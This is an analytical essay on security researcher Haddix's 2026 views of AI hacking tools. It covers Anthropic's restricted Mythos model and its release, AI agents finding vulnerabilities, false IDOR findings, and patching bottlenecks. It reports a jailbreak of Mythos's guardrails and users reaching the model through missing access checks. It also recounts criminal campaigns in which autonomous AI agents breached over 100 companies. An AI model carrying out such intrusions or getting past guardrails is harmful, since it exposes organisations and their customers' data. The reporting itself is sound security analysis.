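Beginners also practise in capture-the-flag contests, where players solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text. Haddix says these contests are in crisis because AI can now solve most of the puzzles, including some that took their designers months to build. At a recent conference in Denver, the runner-up had basically left the puzzles to Claude Code. Some designers now limit how fast players can submit requests, or plant text in the puzzles to mislead an AI, but Haddix doesn't think anyone has a good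 solution.

He suggests going back to live hacking events, with perhaps 15 people in a room testing a real company's site under contract. He thinks AI couldn't trivially solve that format. Thacker and JD's results make this doubtful, since their bot found flaws in the live systems of real companies. Beginners could still benefit from seeing how other people work, but the organisers would need rules about agents.

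By August, the mood at Arcanum was more cheerful. Bonner, summarising an essay by Haddix, agreed that disappearing entry-level work was a real problem but wrote that the supply of new talent was fine. He mentioned a ten-year-old who had solved all five prompt injection challenges at the company's DEF CON table. That is impressive, but it doesn't address the shortage Haddix described in May, which was of jobs in which beginners can learn.

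## His response to Mythos and the limits he sees

Haddix's May 2026 post in Executive Offense, based on his live session with Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW, is more sceptical than his February piece on agents. But he had been urging caution before Mythos appeared. On 2 April, five days before Anthropic announced it, Executive Offense ran his post about the RSA security conference with "Reality Checks" in the title.

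The announcement didn't change what he told security chiefs to worry about either. Twelve days later, in Executive Offense's *CISO Tea Time*, he listed the four things that he and other security leaders blamed for most breaches: stolen credentials, flaws in internet-facing equipment such as VPN appliances, malicious software packages, and staff using unapproved AI tools. He didn't list AI that finds new flaws, and he called everything outside the four "a rounding error". The only vendor he recommended was Flare, his former part-time employer, which advertised in the issue.

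### Scale and skill

His central argument in May was that "we didn't have a skill problem. We had a scale problem." He doesn't think finding bugs in source code is especially hard. There were never enough people to read all of Firefox, or every driver in the Linux kernel, and AI can read all of it.

If he is right, a model run on well-maintained code should find many flaws quickly. That is roughly what happened at the security company Palo Alto Networks. According to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by Chris Hughes, AI models found 75 vulnerabilities across the company's 130-odd products in one month, and did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. The newsletter calls this seven times the usual monthly total of about five, but 75 is fifteen times five, so the two figures probably measure different things.

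The argument also implies that the surge should fade once AI has worked through the old code. In August, Forrester's *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* left open whether the industry faced a flood of vulnerabilities or was clearing a backlog.

Part of the Palo Alto result looks more like skill. The models combined several minor flaws into critical attacks, which a scanner looking at each flaw separately would have missed. Joshua Wright of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says an exploit for an unknown flaw used to take months of specialised research and cost millions to buy from a broker, and that AI has removed that barrier.

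Haddix and Wright are partly talking about different jobs. Haddix means spotting a flaw in code, while Wright means turning one into a working attack, which fewer people could do. And although the security industry as a whole had plenty of people who could find an IDOR, a given company or criminal might have had none. Renaud Feil, who runs the French penetration testing company Synacktiv, said in a September talk that AI "requires money and aims to replace skill" (Feil, 2026, *AI, hacking and the end of the world*). He would therefore expect it to favour defenders, who have traditionally had the money.

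### The restricted release

Haddix understood Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos, but he would have preferred a wider release. Anthropic gave access to large companies with mature security programmes, while defenders at small companies had to wait.

The debate reminded Haddix and Dolan-Gavitt of the early 2000s, when researchers argued about whether to publish the details of software flaws. Metasploit, a toolkit that packages known exploits, raised the same worry about arming attackers. Haddix thinks Mythos poses a different kind of risk. A defender can usually block a known exploit by installing a patch, but Mythos can search continuously and find zero-days, flaws that have no patch yet because the software's maker doesn't know about them.

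He didn't expect the restriction on Mythos to last. He said a group on the chat service Discord had already reached the model by guessing its name, because nothing checked whether they were allowed to use it. He predicted a wider release if the model was as good as advertised.

That took about a month. In Executive Offense's *FireSideChats*, posted on 22 June, Haddix and his co-host Ryan discussed Fable, a version of Mythos with added guardrails that Anthropic had opened to the public. They described significant gains in code auditing, the use for which Haddix had rated AI highest in May. After four days, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way past the guardrails, and reported it to the US government, which used export controls to cut off anyone who wasn't a US citizen. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis of US model licensing dates the models' return to 1 July. Haddix and Ryan thought no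 developer could completely prevent jailbreaks. They also pointed to GLM 5.2, an open model from China that was getting close to the paid ones.

Other models had weakened the case for the restriction earlier. An earlier issue of Resilient Cyber credits XBOW with showing that GPT-5.5 gave similar hacking ability to anyone with a ChatGPT subscription. tl;dr sec's *Dissecting Mythos, The $0 Security Stack, GitHub Action Red Team Framework* rounds up work on reproducing Mythos's bugs with public models. This evidence is weaker, because reproducing a bug is easier than discovering it when the researcher knows where to look. Still, Palo Alto Networks estimated in May that defenders had only three to five months before attackers would have the same abilities. The restriction probably gave defenders a few extra months at most.

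### The mistaken IDOR report

Haddix doubts that models can judge business logic, meaning the rules an application is supposed to follow. He gives the example of an agent that reported a "critical IDOR" in a client's application. He found that the data was public and that the client had meant the address to be open.

He doesn't say what the data was, but a staff directory illustrates the problem. Suppose an agent changes the number in a request and gets a different employee's name and phone number. It correctly concludes that the server doesn't check who is asking. The same request and response would be fine for a hospital that wants patients to be able to ring its wards, but at a women's refuge the flaw could get someone killed.

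More testing may not settle the matter. A second test account can prove that one user can read another's record, as XBOW's agent did with the shopping carts, but not that the site's owner wanted to prevent it. XBOW's case was easier because no shop wants to publish its customers' addresses. The source code may not help either, because a check that a developer left out on purpose looks the same as one that a developer forgot. The agent can look for clues, such as whether the site shows the directory to people who haven't logged in, but companies also publish things by mistake, so somebody has to tell the agent what the owner intended.

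A smarter model would make better guesses but would still be guessing, so this is the most durable of the limits Haddix describes. Later evidence mostly supports him. In a November interview, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague, who runs the bug bounty platform, said AI is good at finding familiar types of bugs but less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business operates. One of her examples was a refund process that someone can abuse.

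In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 72% of researchers named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category, and 68% said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. This shows where researchers are moving, but not that AI can't follow them. HackerOne also makes its money from human researchers. The payments, which rose 26% in the first half of 2026, are somewhat better evidence because customers don't have to keep running bounties. Sprague wouldn't say how long the human advantage will last.

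Demand for Synacktiv's assessments has also surged. Feil asked whether the surge was temporary, before AI takes over, or a lasting market for human verification, but didn't claim to know.

### Testing running systems

In May, Haddix also wrote that models and tools were "not especially great" at assessing live, running software. He saw the most value in source auditing and left open how well Mythos would do at black-box testing.

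This claim has aged worst. That same month, Resilient Cyber reported results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Mythos had become the first model to complete two of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One involved a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The institute also found that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Simulated networks are tidier than real companies' networks, but XBOW's evaluation and Thacker and JD's bot had also shown agents doing well on live websites.

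Evidence then came from attacks on real companies by criminals and suspected spies. *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the earliest case, which the malware research group OALABS reported in June. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story that ran in Claims Journal, covers three more, uncovered by the security companies Gambit and NorForge. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) describes the last, a campaign that Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, links with moderate confidence to Chinese intelligence collection.

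| Investigator | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OALABS | Reported in June | At least 14 companies breached |
| Gambit | Reported in August | Seven organisations breached |
| Gambit | Reported in September | 25 companies breached and at least 600,000 credit card records stolen |
| Unit 42 | Attacks in August and September | Access or data at 10 of at least 19 organisations |
| NorForge | Attacks from 25 September into October | More than 100 companies breached, after attempts on over 1,200 sites |

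In the NorForge case, a single hacker gave the agents a few brief instructions and let them work on their own. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. Snorre Fagerland, the NorForge researcher who watched it happen, estimated the total cost at $5,000, or about $50 per success.

Some of these breaches may have been minor. The appliance maker SharkNinja told Reuters that the attacker had reached only a standalone site with product support information, and Reuters couldn't establish how much data the attacker took overall. Others were clearly serious. The attackers' logs recorded access to more than a million member records at a US teachers' union.

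Being able to break into live systems doesn't make agents good penetration testers. The NorForge hacker got into roughly one site in twelve and could ignore the rest. A tester has one client and has to find as many flaws in its systems as possible without damaging anything. False findings also wasted only tokens for the hacker, while a tester who passes them on wastes the client's time. Haddix's warning still applies to penetration testing, though he would now have to word it more narrowly.

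The cases differ on scale and skill. The attackers Unit 42 studied used familiar flaws, including IDORs, and weak and default passwords. Unit 42's researchers concluded that AI had increased the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity. One person or a small team had targeted 19 organisations within two weeks. This matches Haddix's argument about scale, applied to attackers, and the weak and default passwords also fit his April list.

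The OALABS intruder, by contrast, had almost no hacking ability and wrote vague prompts full of typos. The researchers got his files because he kept his tools on a hacked server whose owner happened to know them. AI made him skilled enough to break in but not to avoid getting caught. Fagerland, who has nearly three decades in security, was impressed by some of the agents' techniques and said they were "not script kiddie stuff", meaning beyond an amateur running other people's tools.

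None of these accounts mentions Mythos. The attackers in Unit 42's account used models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu, including GLM 5.2, which Haddix had singled out in June. The attacks also don't fit his contrast with Metasploit very well. An IDOR in a company's own website isn't a known exploit that someone can package, but finding one doesn't require a model like Mythos. Small organisations did need better tools, as he said, but public models could already have found many of the flaws that let these attackers in.

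### Inflated findings

Haddix called a lot of the reported AI vulnerability findings inflated. He said that a huge portion were source-assisted, that many of the bugs weren't exploitable, and that others were in weak targets. He described one sort of project by saying, "if I sneezed at that project it would have fallen over". He was criticizing AI penetration testing in general, not only Anthropic, which is to his credit since he had just appeared with XBOW. But he gave no count and named no study, so nobody can check how large the source-assisted portion is.

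He tells readers to look at the type of flaw, the target, and whether anyone has confirmed that the bug is exploitable. Mozilla is a good test case because it credited Mythos with 271 bug fixes in Firefox. Resilient Cyber cites an analysis by the blog Flying Penguin, which found that these fixes may trace back to as few as three credited CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. That suggests the 271 figure was misleading. But a software maker can put many fixes under one CVE, so the rest weren't necessarily worthless, and Firefox is not a weak target.

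Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, tried Mythos on more than 50 of its own code repositories. According to Resilient Cyber, the model wrote code to trigger each bug it suspected, ran it, and tried again if it failed. This partly answers the complaint about exploitability. The model had access to the source code, which is no drawback for a company checking its own code but matters to a buyer who wants to know what an outsider could do.

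The newsletter also reports that VulnCheck, a vulnerability research company, saw signs of slop in the early AI submissions and found that later ones were better, much as curl did. Haddix's charge was probably fairer in the spring than it is now.

### Fixing flaws

Haddix wrote that companies have had scanners, bug bounties and penetration tests for decades and have never been short of bugs. "The bottleneck is fixing them," he wrote, and he describes this point as his soapbox.

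For a single flaw, someone has to decide how urgent it is, find out who owns the affected system, and locate every machine that runs the software. Then someone has to write and review a patch, make sure it doesn't break anything else, get approval, and close the ticket. The details differ for every company and application, and the model doesn't come with any of this. Haddix expected AI to produce ten times as many findings and make the work ten times harder.

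Haddix argues both that companies have never been short of bugs and that security's problem was too few people looking for them. These claims seem to conflict, but they can both be true if the first is about long lists of known flaws inside companies and the second is about shared code, such as the Linux kernel, that nobody had read closely. In that case, AI makes software safer only where somebody can keep up with the fixes.

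Disclosures have risen, but not tenfold at the companies Resilient Cyber lists. It cites VulnCheck's figures for the year up to May, which show CVEs up 563% for Chrome, 157% for Mozilla and 114% for the network equipment maker F5. FIRST, an association of security response teams, estimated about 59,000 CVEs for all software in 2026.

Attackers will probably never exploit most of these vulnerabilities. Resilient Cyber reported in June, citing the company Root Evidence, that only 1.4% of CVEs are ever exploited. That would be about 830 of this year's total, though a company can't tell which ones. The share may also rise, since it reflects a time when an attack took more work than spending $50 on tokens.

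A patch doesn't end the problem either. In November, Gibler (2026) drew attention in *Newsletter* to the gap between a patch's public release and defenders' response. During that time, attackers can study the patch to see what it fixes.

Haddix thinks AI could help with the dull parts of the job. For example, an agent could use MCP to open and close tickets or keep the list of a company's machines up to date. He advises security teams to break their process into small steps and automate the ones they can, but he doesn't expect the process to run without people any time soon. In April, he had told companies in Executive Offense to get rid of VPN appliances where possible instead of trying to patch them faster.

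### Threat modelling

In the May post, he most firmly endorses using AI to decide which new projects need a security review. A company sets up an internal website where staff describe what they plan to build and which technologies they will use. A model then scores the project from 1 to 10 against a list of risks the security team has written. The model runs at a low temperature, which makes its answers vary less, so that similar projects get similar scores.

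A project that scores 7 or more gets an in-depth threat model from the security team, and anything lower waits for a regular scheduled assessment. A returns page that stores customers' bank details might score 8, while a page listing shop opening hours might score 2.

Haddix says the quality of the results depends on first telling the model about the business, including which data is private and what the company exposes on purpose. The agent lacked this information when it reported the false IDOR. It is easier to get at this stage because the people filling in the form know what they intend to build.

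He says he has seen the system working at multiple organisations, but he doesn't name them or give any results. The main risk is that a dangerous project gets a low score, since the security team then won't look at it closely until much later. A company could check for this by having the team review a few low-scoring projects each month.
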